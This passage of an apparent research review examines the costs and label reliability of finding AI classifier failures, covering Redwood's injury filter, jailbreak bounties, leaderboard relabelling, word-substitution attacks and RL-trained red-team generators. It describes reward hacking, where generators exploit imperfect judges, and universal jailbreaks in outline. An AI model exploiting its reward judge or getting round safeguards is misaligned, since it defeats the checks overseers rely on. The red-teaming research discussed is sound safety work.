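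Readability made little difference where people didn't need to read the whole string, as with a method that only capitalises the first letter. For a method that checks email addresses, people were right on 90% of the conventional strings and 72% of the readable ones. This could be chance, but it makes sense because a readable string might be an email address, while random characters obviously aren't. Adversarial candidates also tend to be plausible. A language model can make them fluent, which saves reading time, but those that get past a good classifier are often hard for people to judge too.

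### What generation costs

Generation is cheap enough that its cost is rarely the deciding factor. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system whose two runs cost $116 in total and used no human labels. The generator's share was negligible, while judge models took between 54% and 72% of the money because three of them scored every sample. A run of the system described in *AgenticRed* (2026) cost between $500 and $1,000, nearly all of it for five days' use of three GPUs.

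At Redwood's price, $116 would buy about 350 human labels and $1,000 would buy about 3,000. Redwood's paraphrase round needed more than 12,500 labels. Even $1,000 of computing would have added less than 40 cents to the cost of each of the round's 2,600 failures.

### What happens as the target improves

Both writing and labelling take more work per error found when the target model makes fewer mistakes. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people wrote examples to fool language-understanding models over three rounds, with a better model each round. About one in five examples in the first round was a verified error, but the rate across all three rounds was below one in ten. Writers needed more tries and more time per error in the later rounds. The error rate rose slightly in the third round, when writers had a wider range of source texts.

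In a more recent OpenAI paper, *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them, and hired 127 people to attack it before and after the training. A program decided whether each attack had worked, so no human labelling was needed and the figures reflect only how hard the attacks were to write. The testers' success rate per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4% after the training, even though they made more attempts at each task (52 on average, up from 33).

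For each task, Guo and colleagues offered a shared bounty of $30 per person assigned, usually $510 in total, which those who succeeded divided. Testers succeeded in 36.2% of their tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. If every bounty was paid in full, each success cost about $83 before the training and $256 after it, on top of base pay.

The increase can be much steeper. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak in two models released six months apart. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets round the safeguards on a whole range of harmful requests, in this case about biology. The time rose about 40-fold, and the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the change as from minutes to several hours.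 Not all models or kinds of request showed such progress. A universal jailbreak produces many failures at once, so those hours are not comparable with the 13 minutes that Redwood's contractors spent on a single snippet.

For labelling, the earlier yield formula, turned upside down, gives the number of candidates that people must read per failure:

1 / y = 1 + (1 − p)k / (pm).

In the earlier example, 80% of the paraphrases described an injury (p = 0.8) and the classifier passed 90% of the harmless ones (k = 0.9). People read 3.25 candidates per failure found when the classifier misses 10% of injuries (m = 0.1), 23.5 when it misses 1%, and 226 when it misses 0.1%. At Redwood's price, with one label per candidate, finding a failure costs about $1.10, $7.80 and $75 respectively. Once misses are rare, a further tenfold drop in the miss rate raises the labelling cost per failure nearly tenfold.

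Adversarial training roughly doubled the time Redwood's contractors needed to write an input that made the model fail. Nobody knows whether the time needed to find one by labelling paraphrases would have risen faster, because Redwood ran only one round of paraphrasing. If labelling time does rise faster, a developer might start by labelling generated candidates while the target model is weak, then switch to paying writers as it improves.

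Making the generator keep the injury more reliably could delay that, because people would have fewer harmless candidates to read. By the formula, with a classifier that misses 1% of injuries, raising p from 0.8 to 0.98 cuts the reading from 23.5 candidates per failure to 2.8, which would cost about 95 cents. The generator would have to write about 100 paraphrases for each failure, but the classifier would discard nearly all of them before anyone read them.

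## How good the labels are on machine-made, hard inputs

The costs above are based on the assumption that the labels are right, but labellers make mistakes, and a search for failures tends to collect them. The target's verdict and the human label can differ because the target is wrong, because the labeller made a mistake, or because the question has no clear answer and the labeller happened to choose a different answer from the target. The last two cases may be rare enough to ignore in a random sample, but they can be common among the disagreements that a search is looking for, and their share grows as the target makes fewer mistakes.

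### Where Redwood's labellers disagreed

Ziegler and colleagues report that the two people who labelled each of Redwood's test snippets disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary snippets and 10.2% of the adversarial ones, which contractors had written with the rewriting tool.

Part of this 26-fold difference comes from the mix of texts. Only 2.4% of the ordinary snippets contained an injury, so two people who said "no" to almost everything would almost always agree. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two labellers, allows for this:

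κ = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

If each labeller says "yes" to a share q of the snippets, the disagreement expected by chance is 2q(1 − q). That is 4.8% for the ordinary snippets, which gives a kappa of about 0.92. Labellers found an injury in 84% of the test rewrites, and if that share holds for all the adversarial snippets, the kappa for those snippets is about 0.62. By this rough calculation, the adversarial snippets were harder to label, but the raw percentages make the difference look larger than it is.

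Most of the few injuries that the classifiers missed in the ordinary test set were also unclear. Redwood's four classifiers, the original and one from after each round of adversarial training, missed four snippets between them. When the researchers reread these, they thought only one was clearly injurious. In that one, a character says "I won't die forgotten", and the completion adds "Not like Alex." In one of the unclear snippets, someone tells Logan that he didn't look so good last time, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk.

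The original classifier missed two snippets: the Alex snippet and one that mentions a character's "past life", which is only technically an injury because it implies that the character once died. The $10,000 estimate for random labelling is based on those two snippets. If only clear injuries counted, the cost could easily be twice as high. The final classifier caught the Alex snippet, and neither of its two misses was a clear injury.

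Some other adversarial snippets are hard because the injury is easy to miss. In one, John promises to text Sara about the weather if he manages to wound someone. The completion is his message, which forecasts snow and so implies that he wounded someone. Whether two labellers agree on this snippet probably depends on how carefully each of them read the prompt.

### Redwood's checks on its labellers

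Redwood used more than 100 labellers, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Each had to pass a test by labelling ten snippets and matching the answers Redwood's staff had chosen. A test this short can catch someone who has misunderstood the rules, but it will often miss someone who is occasionally careless. A labeller who gets 5% of such snippets wrong would still pass 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Redwood also audited some of the later labels.

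The labellers did not know where a snippet came from, so they could not assume that an adversarial one must contain an injury. Hiding the source works only if it isn't obvious from the text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could tell real film-review sentences from ones altered by an automatic attack. People were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3's paraphrases read more smoothly than those altered sentences, so they were probably harder to recognise.

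A third person, a more trusted auditor, settled disagreements about test snippets. When a training snippet had conflicting labels, a label from Redwood's staff took priority, followed by the most common answer. Ties went to the answer that rated the snippet as more injurious.

### What happens when failures are rare

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are true failures. Suppose also that the labellers are good, catching 95% of the true failures and wrongly flagging only 0.5% of the other candidates. On average, they will flag 9.5 true failures and about 50 candidates that aren't failures, so only 16% of the flagged candidates will be true failures.

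In general, if π is the share of candidates that are failures, a the share of failures that labellers catch and b the share of other candidates that they wrongly flag, then

share of flags that are real = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

Labelling errors hardly matter when the yield is high. If 21% of the candidates were failures, as with Redwood's paraphrases, the same labellers would be right about 98% of their flags. But yields fall as the target improves. In the earlier example of a classifier that misses 0.1% of injuries, people read 226 candidates for each failure. At that rate, more than half of the examples these labellers flagged, at $75 each, would be labelling errors.

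A second label helps a great deal if the two labellers' mistakes are independent. If a candidate counts only when both people flag it, the chance of a wrong flag drops from 0.5% to 0.0025%. Out of the 10,000 candidates, the two labellers would then confirm 9 real failures and, on average, 0.25 false ones, so 97% of the confirmed failures would be real. The second label adds little work, because the second person reads only the 59 or so candidates that the first one flagged. However, requiring both flags slightly raises the chance of rejecting a real failure.

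### Inputs that confuse everyone

It's reasonable to assume that labellers make slips independently, such as pressing the wrong key or skipping a line, but not that they misjudge ambiguous or misleading inputs independently, because whatever confused the first labeller will probably confuse the second.

Suppose 10 of the 50 wrong flags are on candidates that everyone misreads, and the other 40 are slips. The second label removes nearly all the slips but none of the 10. That leaves about 9 real failures and 10 false ones, so only 47% of the confirmed failures are real, instead of 97%. Asking more people would not change this. The problem is worse in an adversarial search because it turns up many hard inputs.

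This problem predates language models. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a 1992 attempt by Lang and Baum to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The learning algorithm generated images for people to label. These were typically something like a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and the attempt failed because people labelled them very inconsistently.

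The algorithm's choice of questions was sensible in theory, because a reliable label on an image near the boundary between 5s and 7s helps a learner locate that boundary much more than a label on an obvious 5. But people are usually inconsistent about exactly where a category ends, as Angluin and colleagues note from studies in cognitive psychology. Modern generators produce far more realistic images and text than that algorithm did, which removes the meaningless blurs but not cases like Logan's, where the sentence is fluent and the facts are missing.

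Angluin and colleagues distinguish errors that change when a question is repeated from persistent errors, where the same question always gets the same wrong answer. Repeating the question can correct only the first kind. For inputs that people can't classify, they suggest allowing the answer "I don't know" and then accepting whatever label the trained model assigns. They reason that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter which label the model assigns.

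They also studied people who guess instead of admitting that they don't know. For some kinds of concept, a learner may need vastly more questions when some answers are wrong than when the same answers are missing. This is a worst-case mathematical result, but it's a good argument for giving labellers an "unsure" button.

Redwood counted "unsure" labels as injurious in training, which makes sense for a filter that is meant to be cautious. It would be a poor rule for counting failures, because every unclear snippet that the classifier passed would become a confirmed failure. In the test set, labellers had no "unsure" option. It was missing for the ordinary snippets because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the labellers, and Redwood then removed it for the adversarial ones to be consistent. Labellers had to choose, and they marked many borderline rewrites as injurious.

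Another way to reduce confusion is to ask a clearer question. Ziegler, writing as dmz, later suggested counting an injury only if the completion describes it vividly. He suggested this in order to study failures that require some skill from the model, but it would also leave labellers with less to disagree about. But a filter built on this definition could ignore deaths that a text only implies.

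### Rechecking labels without knowing the verdict

*AI Security Leaderboard* measured how many apparent errors by its automated evaluator were really human errors. Five experts from the research team had labelled 600 responses to attempted jailbreaks from four commercial models. They first labelled ten shared examples and refined the instructions where they disagreed, but some decisions were still difficult. For the most technical requests, a response counted as a jailbreak only if it was specific enough for an expert to check its accuracy.

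The evaluator and the labeller disagreed on 84 of the 600 responses. Reviewers then labelled those 84 again, seeing only the request and the response. They overturned 18 (21%) of the original human labels. In 16 of those 18 cases, the labeller had seen a jailbreak and the reviewers saw none. The other two were the reverse.

For comparison, a second expert also labelled a fifth of the full sample, with a kappa of 0.80. Since the labellers marked 43% of the responses as jailbreaks, this kappa implies that two experts disagreed on about 10% of responses. So when the evaluator had already disagreed with the original label, a fresh label was about twice as likely to contradict it, as the selection effect predicts.

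The results for each model look a lot like the base-rate example:

| Target | Responses | First labelled as jailbreaks | Overturned on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 228 | 163 | 3 (2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 172 | 92 | 8 (9%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The labeling mistakes made almost no difference for Grok, which the attacks broke most of the time. But all five apparent jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 were labeling mistakes, so a developer who relied on the first labels would have reported a 5% failure rate for a model with no confirmed failures in the sample. Five cases are very few, but a few wrong labels matter most for models that rarely fail.

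The review also lowered the evaluator's false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. This correction probably makes the evaluator look a little better than it is. The reviewers checked only cases where it disagreed with the labeller, so every label they changed turned an apparent evaluator error into a correct verdict. They did not recheck the other 516 responses, where the evaluator and the labeller may sometimes have made the same mistake.

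### Whether automatic text attacks keep their labels

Many automatic attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms or typos until the classifier changes its answer. Like the early attacks on images, they rely on the assumption that a small change leaves the correct label the same. People who check the results often find that the label has changed.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied a range of such attacks to five standard language tasks, including deciding whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. Five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each example that passed a set of automatic filters. To qualify, workers had to label at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples correctly. The researchers kept an example only if at least four of the five workers chose the original label.

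Only about 10% of the generated examples survived. Most of the loss came from automatic filters, although the paper's abstract attributes it to changed meanings and misled annotators. The filters removed 60–80% of the examples for failing to fool all three of the models used in the tests or for changing too many words. Disagreement among the workers eliminated 30–40% of the rest, and a changed majority label eliminated a further 20–30%, so people rejected roughly half or more of the examples they saw.

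The filters may have increased the share of invalid examples. An edit that changes a sentence's meaning should change every competent model's answer, so requiring examples to fool three models favours invalid examples as well as strong ones.

Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.38 across the five tasks before the researchers filtered the examples using workers' votes, and from 0.44 to 0.67 afterwards. Some improvement was inevitable, because the filtering removed examples that workers disagreed about. Even on the remaining examples, a single worker's label matched the majority only 85–92% of the time.

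Agreement depends on the kind of edit. On the film reviews, kappa was 0.50 for an attack that adds typos and between 0.20 and 0.24 for three attacks that substitute words. Readers can easily see that "fo01ish" means "foolish". It's harder to tell whether a question about who has "infected your life the most" still means the same as one about who has influenced it the most.

Morris and colleagues asked people to compare original texts with versions altered by two of the word-substitution attacks and rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28 for an attack called TextFooler and 2.70 for one that uses a genetic algorithm, both below 4, which meant "agree". In one of TextFooler's edits, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative,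 and many readers would agree with the new label.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that its edits preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85–95%, depending on the dataset, to 5–15%. The drop suggests that much of the original success rate came from loose standards, though some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because strict rules also reject some good edits.

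Other studies found that the labels were much more reliable. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), workers labelled 100 altered IMDb film reviews and the 100 originals, and their accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered ones. A later study, described below, found that 93% of TextFooler's successful edits to IMDb reviews kept the original sentiment, even though Morris and colleagues' raters had scored its IMDb edits only 3.41 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

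These results are compatible, because a text can change its meaning without changing its label. IMDb reviews are long, and a few odd words seldom hide whether the writer liked the film. After one of TextFooler's edits, a review called a film "one of the neatest movies i ve ever seen", and raters still gave it the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative. A short sentence's label can depend on a single word. Redwood's snippets are closer to that case, since their label depends on what one sentence adds to the story.

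### Edits by people and by machines

The study with the 93% figure, *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), is also the best direct evidence that labelling generated inputs can work better than having people write them. In it, 43 Mechanical Turk workers attacked a sentiment classifier by replacing single words in IMDb reviews. They saw the classifier's answer after every change and had instructions to preserve the meaning and grammar. Four automatic attacks worked on the same 170 reviews. Other people then rated the sentiment of every resulting text, with an average of between three and four raters per text.

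| Who or what made the edits | Fooled the classifier | Kept the sentiment when the classifier was fooled | Kept the sentiment when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 58% | 90% |
| Genetic algorithm | 38% | 86% | 98% |
| BAE | 43% | 82% | 97% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | no cases |
| TextFooler | 99% | 93% | one case |

The last two columns show the selection effect again. People's edits kept the sentiment 90% of the time when they failed to fool the classifier, but only 58% of the time when they succeeded. In the other 42% of the successful edits, the classifier's new answer was arguably correct. The drop was smaller for the genetic algorithm and for BAE, which uses a language model to suggest replacements.

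The automatic attacks preserved the sentiment much more often than people did. Counting only the edits that kept it, people succeeded on roughly 28% of the reviews and TextFooler on roughly 92%. Texts that kept their sentiment sounded about equally natural whether a person or a program had edited them. All the sentiment percentages are somewhat high, because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, where the label is least clear.

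Replacing single words is an unnatural way to write, so the workers might have done better if they could have rephrased whole sentences. But Redwood's contractors could do that, and only 46% of their hand-written snippets contained an injury.

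## Training a judge on the labels and searching against it

When people label candidates directly, each label covers one candidate. A generator trained by reinforcement learning needs a verdict on every attempt, and it makes far more attempts than people can read. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models for 200 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 102,000 responses. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also needed on the order of 100,000 verdicts when they trained without a substitute judge. At Redwood's price of 33 cents per label, labeling 102,000 responses would cost about $34,000 per run, and training would have to pause at every step while people read the next batch.

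A judge avoids most of this work, because people label thousands of outputs once and the judge then scores every attempt. According to *Active Attacks* (2025), a main attraction of reinforcement learning for red teaming is that the classifier's score makes a large human-labelled set of attacks unnecessary. Some developers also skip the labels used to train the judge. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the judge is either a small general-purpose language model or the target itself, and it follows a rubric that another model wrote.

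### From samples to attacks

Casper and colleagues begin with the target's own outputs. Their method has three steps, which give *Explore, Establish, Exploit* its title.

To explore, the researchers collect varied outputs. A random sample would consist mostly of whatever the target writes most often, so they sort the outputs into groups and sample evenly from each. They record the target's activations (the numbers inside the network) at the end of each output, then use K-means clustering to group outputs with similar activations. If 90% of outputs fell into one of ten groups, that group would supply only 10% of the sample.

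People define what counts as a failure by reading the sample, choosing a set of labels and applying them. Failures are often rare, so the researchers add automatic paraphrases to balance the classes before training their ensemble of five classifiers. Each paraphrase keeps the label of the original without anyone checking it, and Redwood's experience with GPT-3 suggests that some of these labels will be wrong.

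Reinforcement learning trains a smaller language model, GPT-2-large, to write prompts that exploit the target's weaknesses. The target completes each prompt. The reward is the judge's confidence that the completion is a failure, plus a bonus for prompts that differ from others in the same batch. People take no part in this step.

Casper and colleagues first tried the method on toxic text from the language model GPT-2-xl. They used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers, so they could score the search's results by the same standard as the training labels. By that standard, less than 1% of GPT-2-xl's unprompted sentences were toxic, compared with 31% of its completions of the generator's prompts. The judge had identified only 76% of toxic sentences in the validation data, so an imperfect judge can still lead a search to failures, at least when another classifier is used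 to define them.

### Eliciting false statements

The second experiment used human labels. The researchers prompted the target, a version of GPT-3, with openings such as "A weird fact:". They removed the 15% of outputs that least resembled factual claims, and clustered the rest with a separate text encoder because they had no access to GPT-3's activations. The resulting dataset, CommonClaim, has 20,000 statements with two human labels each.

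Labellers judged whether a typical adult would find a statement true or false. They labelled "Camels store water in twin bags called humps" true, because it is a common misconception. The aim was to find obviously false statements, which are easier to agree on than obscure errors.

Casper and colleagues expected to need only those two labels, but they found many opinions, vague remarks and little-known facts in the target's outputs, so they added a third label, "neither". The instructions also applied it to statements without enough context and to ungrammatical fragments. The statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived got this label because too few people know it.

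*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls it "criteria drift" when people refine their criteria as they grade outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such changes are genuine or only a reaction to the outputs people happened to read. If a judge will score only one target, it is reasonable for graders to react to that target's outputs, but the developer may need to revise the labels when the target changes.

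The two labellers agreed on 60.5% of the statements. On 27.7%, one chose "neither" and the other chose true or false, and on 11.7%, one chose true and the other chose false. These figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.3, about half the estimate for Redwood's adversarial snippets.

The way the researchers combined the labels also made "neither" hard to learn. A statement with one "true" and one "neither" counted as true, and likewise for false. A statement with one "true" and one "false" counted as neither. Overall, 60% of the statements counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. The labellers contradicted each other on about two thirds of the "neither" statements (11.7 of the 18 percentage points), and both chose "neither" for only the remaining third.

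On validation data, the judge correctly classified 90% of the true statements, 44% of the false ones and 19% of the "neither" ones. It classified 30% of the ordinary outputs as false, although people had labelled only 22% false. If the 44% figure held for the whole sample, the judge would have correctly classified about 10% of the statements as false, and about two thirds of its "false" verdicts would contradict the human label. This is a rough estimate, since the judge probably did better on the statements it had trained on.

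The search raised the share of completions the judge classified as false from 30% to 74%. The generator's prompts were mostly about Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama and Russia, and the completions were about subjects that often attract misinformation.

Casper and colleagues argue in a footnote that the judge doesn't need to be accurate as long as it provides a suitable reward. This is partly right. Reinforcement learning compares attempts, so a judge that wrongly flags many true statements can still be useful if it tends to score false ones higher. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models (judges used in training language models generally) didn't always produce better language models.

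But the judge does have to correctly rank the outputs that the search reaches. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, good predictions on the original data do not guarantee this. No one labeled the completions from the adversarial prompts, so the 74% is the judge's own score, and the yield is unknown.

The published examples suggest that the yield may have been low. In one, presidential nominees "typically purchase steroids have tonsil". Under the labellers' instructions, an ungrammatical fragment like this counts as neither true nor false.

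The training data also contained very little about politics. Of the statements that counted as false, none mentioned Republicans, one mentioned Democrats and one mentioned Obama. Casper and colleagues infer that the judge had generalised and was right to treat the target's political statements as often false. The same evidence fits a search that moved to a subject where the judge had almost no labels and scored statements inaccurately. Labelling 200 of the completions could have shown which explanation was better, and would have cost $66 at Redwood's price.

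Without the diversity bonus, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical, a string consisting mostly of "Donald" and "Trump", so someone labelling the results would have had at most 40 different prompts to read. In the toxicity experiment, the prompts generated without the bonus consisted almost entirely of "would" and "you", and none produced toxic text. Even with the bonus, the published prompts follow only a few patterns, such as Republicans accusing Democrats of something.

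### Two judges that were easier to exploit

Casper and colleagues repeated the search with two other judges. They trained one on about 11,500 claims labelled true or false from *CREAK* (2021), a dataset of claims written by crowdworkers. They trained the other on the CommonClaim statements, with labels from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) instead of people. The accuracy column shows how often each judge agreed with the kind of label it was trained on, for false statements in validation data.

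| Source of the judge's labels | Accuracy on false statements | Ordinary outputs classified as false | Completions of adversarial prompts classified as false | What those completions were like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on the target's outputs | 44% | 30% | 74% | Political, often garbled |
| CREAK | 75% | 61% | 95% | Abusive or violent |
| ChatGPT, on the target's outputs | 63% | 17% | 76% | Abusive, or strings of code-like words |

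The search succeeded by each alternative judge's score, but the completions showed no apparent tendency to be false. Most made no claim that could be true or false. Both judges were more accurate on false statements than the judge trained on human labels was, which supports the view that validation accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a search can exploit a judge.

CREAK excludes subjective, ambiguous and outlandish claims, such as "It is very fun to be audited". This makes the dataset cleaner, but it left the CREAK judge with no examples of text that is neither true nor false. The generator could therefore earn a high reward by making the target produce such text.

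Labelling the target's own outputs and including a "neither" label are not enough by themselves to keep the search from exploiting the judge. The ChatGPT-labelled judge had both features, and the search still exploited it. The comparison with CREAK can't show how much either feature helps, because the CREAK judge differed in the source of its texts, its label set and the amount of data.

The ChatGPT comparison is cleaner because only the labels changed. ChatGPT agreed with the combined human labels on 54% of the statements, and it labelled false only about a quarter of the statements that people had labelled false. This comparison is the experiment's best evidence for using human labels, but it comes from only two training runs and a labelling model that is now several generations old. Current models would probably agree with people more often, and their labels might produce a judge that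 is harder to exploit.

A judge trained on the human labels without the "neither" statements would have been a useful extra control. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes a dataset close to what this would require, a version of CommonClaim with 4,450 statements, balanced between true and false.

Datasets with a third label differ in what it covers. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), the "neither" statements concern invented places and medicines, such as a city called Staakess. A judge trained on these might learn to recognise unfamiliar names but would have seen no examples of opinions, insults or fragments. For a search, the third label needs to cover whatever non-claims the generator might get the target to produce.

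The researchers assessed all three searches largely by reading examples. They also report that the CommonClaim judge did not classify the other two judges' examples as false, but that judge is one of the three being compared. The researchers could have compared the searches' yields if people had labelled a random sample of completions from each search without knowing which judge had guided it.

### When to refresh the labels

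A judge's labels come from the target's ordinary outputs, and a successful search moves away from those. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why this makes the judge unreliable. Let π₁ be the distribution of texts that people labelled, and let πₜ be the distribution of texts after t rounds of training. Write L(θ; π) for the average error of a judge with parameters θ on texts from π. Training picks the θ₁ that minimises L(θ; π₁), but the best judge for the current texts is the θₜ that minimises L(θ; πₜ). By definition,

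L(θ₁; πₜ) ≥ L(θₜ; πₜ).

If no setting of the judge's parameters matches human verdicts everywhere, the gap can remain even with unlimited labels from π₁.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest reweighting the existing labels instead of buying new ones. Each labelled text y gets a weight of πₜ(y)/π₁(y), so a text that the model is now ten times as likely to write counts ten times as much. (Their labels compare two texts, so they multiply the two weights together.) This improved results in their experiments on summarisation and chatbots, but it can't help much when the search has reached a subject that the labels barely cover. For example, CommonClaim had no false statements about Republicans to reweight.

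In that case the judge needs new labels. In 2022, Bai and colleagues collected new human preferences in repeated rounds while training an AI assistant. More recent experiments on how to do this mostly use a model or an automatic rule instead of people. Their results are useful for planning, but the numbers may differ with human labellers.

Ye and Benton give the most detailed figures. A larger language model stood in for the human expert and wrote an assessment and a score for each sampled output. The judge was a smaller model fine-tuned to imitate these assessments. The last column shows each schedule's improvement as a share of the improvement from direct expert scoring.

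| Task | Assessments at the start | Assessments added at each refresh | Steps between refreshes | Improvement achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Short stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | All |
| Research plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | All |

At Redwood's price, the smaller schedules would cost $1,000 at the start and $500 per refresh. Written assessments take longer than yes-or-no labels, so the real cost would be higher.

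The written explanations seem to help. Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the scores alone, with as much data as in the largest schedule, and training exploited it within 200 steps of every refresh. This judge also scored outputs without first writing out its reasoning, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a good reason to have labellers write a sentence or two explaining each verdict.

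A fixed schedule can be too slow because exploitation begins at different points in different runs. For judges that were prompted but not fine-tuned, Ye and Benton collected 100 expert scores every 50 steps and updated the judge when the average score had fallen significantly. A developer searching for failures could check the yield in the same way, but 100 yes-or-no labels give only a rough estimate. If the true yield is 50%, two successive batches will typically differ by about 7 percentage points by chance. If the true yield is 5%, a fall to 3% would be almost impossible to detect.

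Some warning signs require no new human labels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for changes in the distribution of scores, disagreement among judges, and outputs that score unusually high but have weak independent support. A developer could use these signs to decide when to collect a batch of labels.

It is better to refresh the judge too early than too late. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting labels from a large reward model, retraining the judge and training a small language model against it. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was the most reliable approach. When it continued from the previous round's version instead, it often failed to recover from earlier exploitation of the judge. Retraining the judge on all the labels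 collected so far worked better than using only the newest. Exploitation decreased over the rounds but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three.

Restarting a test generator discards what it has learned about the target, but the developer can keep the confirmed failures and use them as seeds.

Refreshing the judge once may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling model against a judge and recorded 20 habits that the judge appeared to reward too much. They built about 15,000 training pairs in which the worse reply had at least one of these habits, and added them to the judge's original 30,000 or so. The judge's accuracy on test data only rose from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a model against the new judge, it exploited that judge too, mostly in new ways. They kept the new judge fixed during that run, so the result doesn't show whether refreshing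 it repeatedly would work.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had more success. They trained a model to find responses that a judge overrated, and added about 1,000 of these to the judge's training data in each round. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Ordinary training against the improved judge could then run for three times as many steps before exploitation began. Searching for the judge's mistakes may have exposed more of them than Baldo and colleagues found by waiting for them to turn up. But Bukharin and colleagues assumed that every such response was worse than an ordinary one, because they thought asking people would be too expensive and difficult.

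*TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains its judge alongside the attacker during the search, using the attacker's latest prompts and the responses to them. A majority vote of several "experts" determines the labels. Human voters could replace the experts if the batches were small enough.

A wrong label does more harm when the batch is small. *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning* (Kapugama, 2025) studies this problem in software testing, with judges that learn from at most 20 labels. To check a label, the method removes that test case from the training data and adds a slightly altered copy, labelled by the current judge. It then retrains the judge and compares the new verdict on the original case with the human label. It repeats this 20 times and marks the label as suspect if more than 15 verdicts contradict it. A second judge, trained without the suspect cases, helps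 choose which of them a person should label again.

Kapugama tested this on 552 faulty programs with a simulated person who gave wrong answers 5%, 10% or 20% of the time. For most programs, the method identified the wrong labels with more than 67% accuracy. The simulated person always answered correctly when asked again, which real labellers often won't do if the input is confusing.

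## Can a generator find errors that the models involved do not know about?

Training a generator to attack a classifier only makes sense if the generator can find texts that the classifier gets wrong. When Redwood Research announced its injury-filter project in 2022, it argued that this shouldn't be expected to work. Its argument has four steps:

1. The generator and the classifier start from the same pretrained model and learn from equivalent data, so they know roughly the same things.
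2. If the generator can learn to write some set of injurious texts reliably, it must have learned what makes those texts injurious.
3. The classifier could have learned the same thing.
4. The classifier should therefore flag all of those texts already, so none of them is a failure.

Redwood's announcement described this as worth testing but not promising enough to pursue. Redwood later added a note to that part, saying that the questions were more subtle than it had thought and that it no longer completely stood by its claims there.

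Ziegler and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument in their paper on the project. They write that if a language model knew better than the best classifier, there would be some way to extract that knowledge, and the result would be the new best classifier. This version doesn't require the two models to have a common origin, but it assumes that extraction is always possible.

Only 21% of GPT-3's 12,514 paraphrases contained an injury, so labelling them all "injurious" without asking anyone would have been wrong about 9,900 times. If nearly all of them had been injurious, the developer could have done this and retrained the classifier on the results. GPT-3 produced thousands of failures, but someone still had to identify them.

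Ziegler and colleagues discussed whether using GPT-3 was cheating, since it was much bigger than their classifier and might have brought in outside knowledge. They thought this was a minor problem, because the paraphrases probably helped by saving people writing time rather than by drawing on any existing ability of GPT-3 to recognise injuries.

### Could have learned, or has learned

The third step of the argument is about what the classifier could have learned, but a search for failures depends on what it actually learned, which can be very different. In a follow-up, dmz reported that Redwood's classifier had failed to fit its own adversarial training data. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites in the validation set as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in 67% of them. It did better at the filter's much stricter threshold, where it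 caught most of the attacks aimed at earlier classifiers.

dmz's explanation was that the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. That only partly undermines Redwood's argument, because a generator of the same size would probably have had trouble learning from those examples too.

Whether a model "knows" something is also hard to define, and Ziegler and colleagues admit they have no good formal definition. They suggest two practical tests. One is to have the story model continue a story after a sentence in which someone is injured, and check whether the continuation shows any sign of the injury. The other is to measure how easily a model can be fine-tuned for a task that depends on the knowledge.

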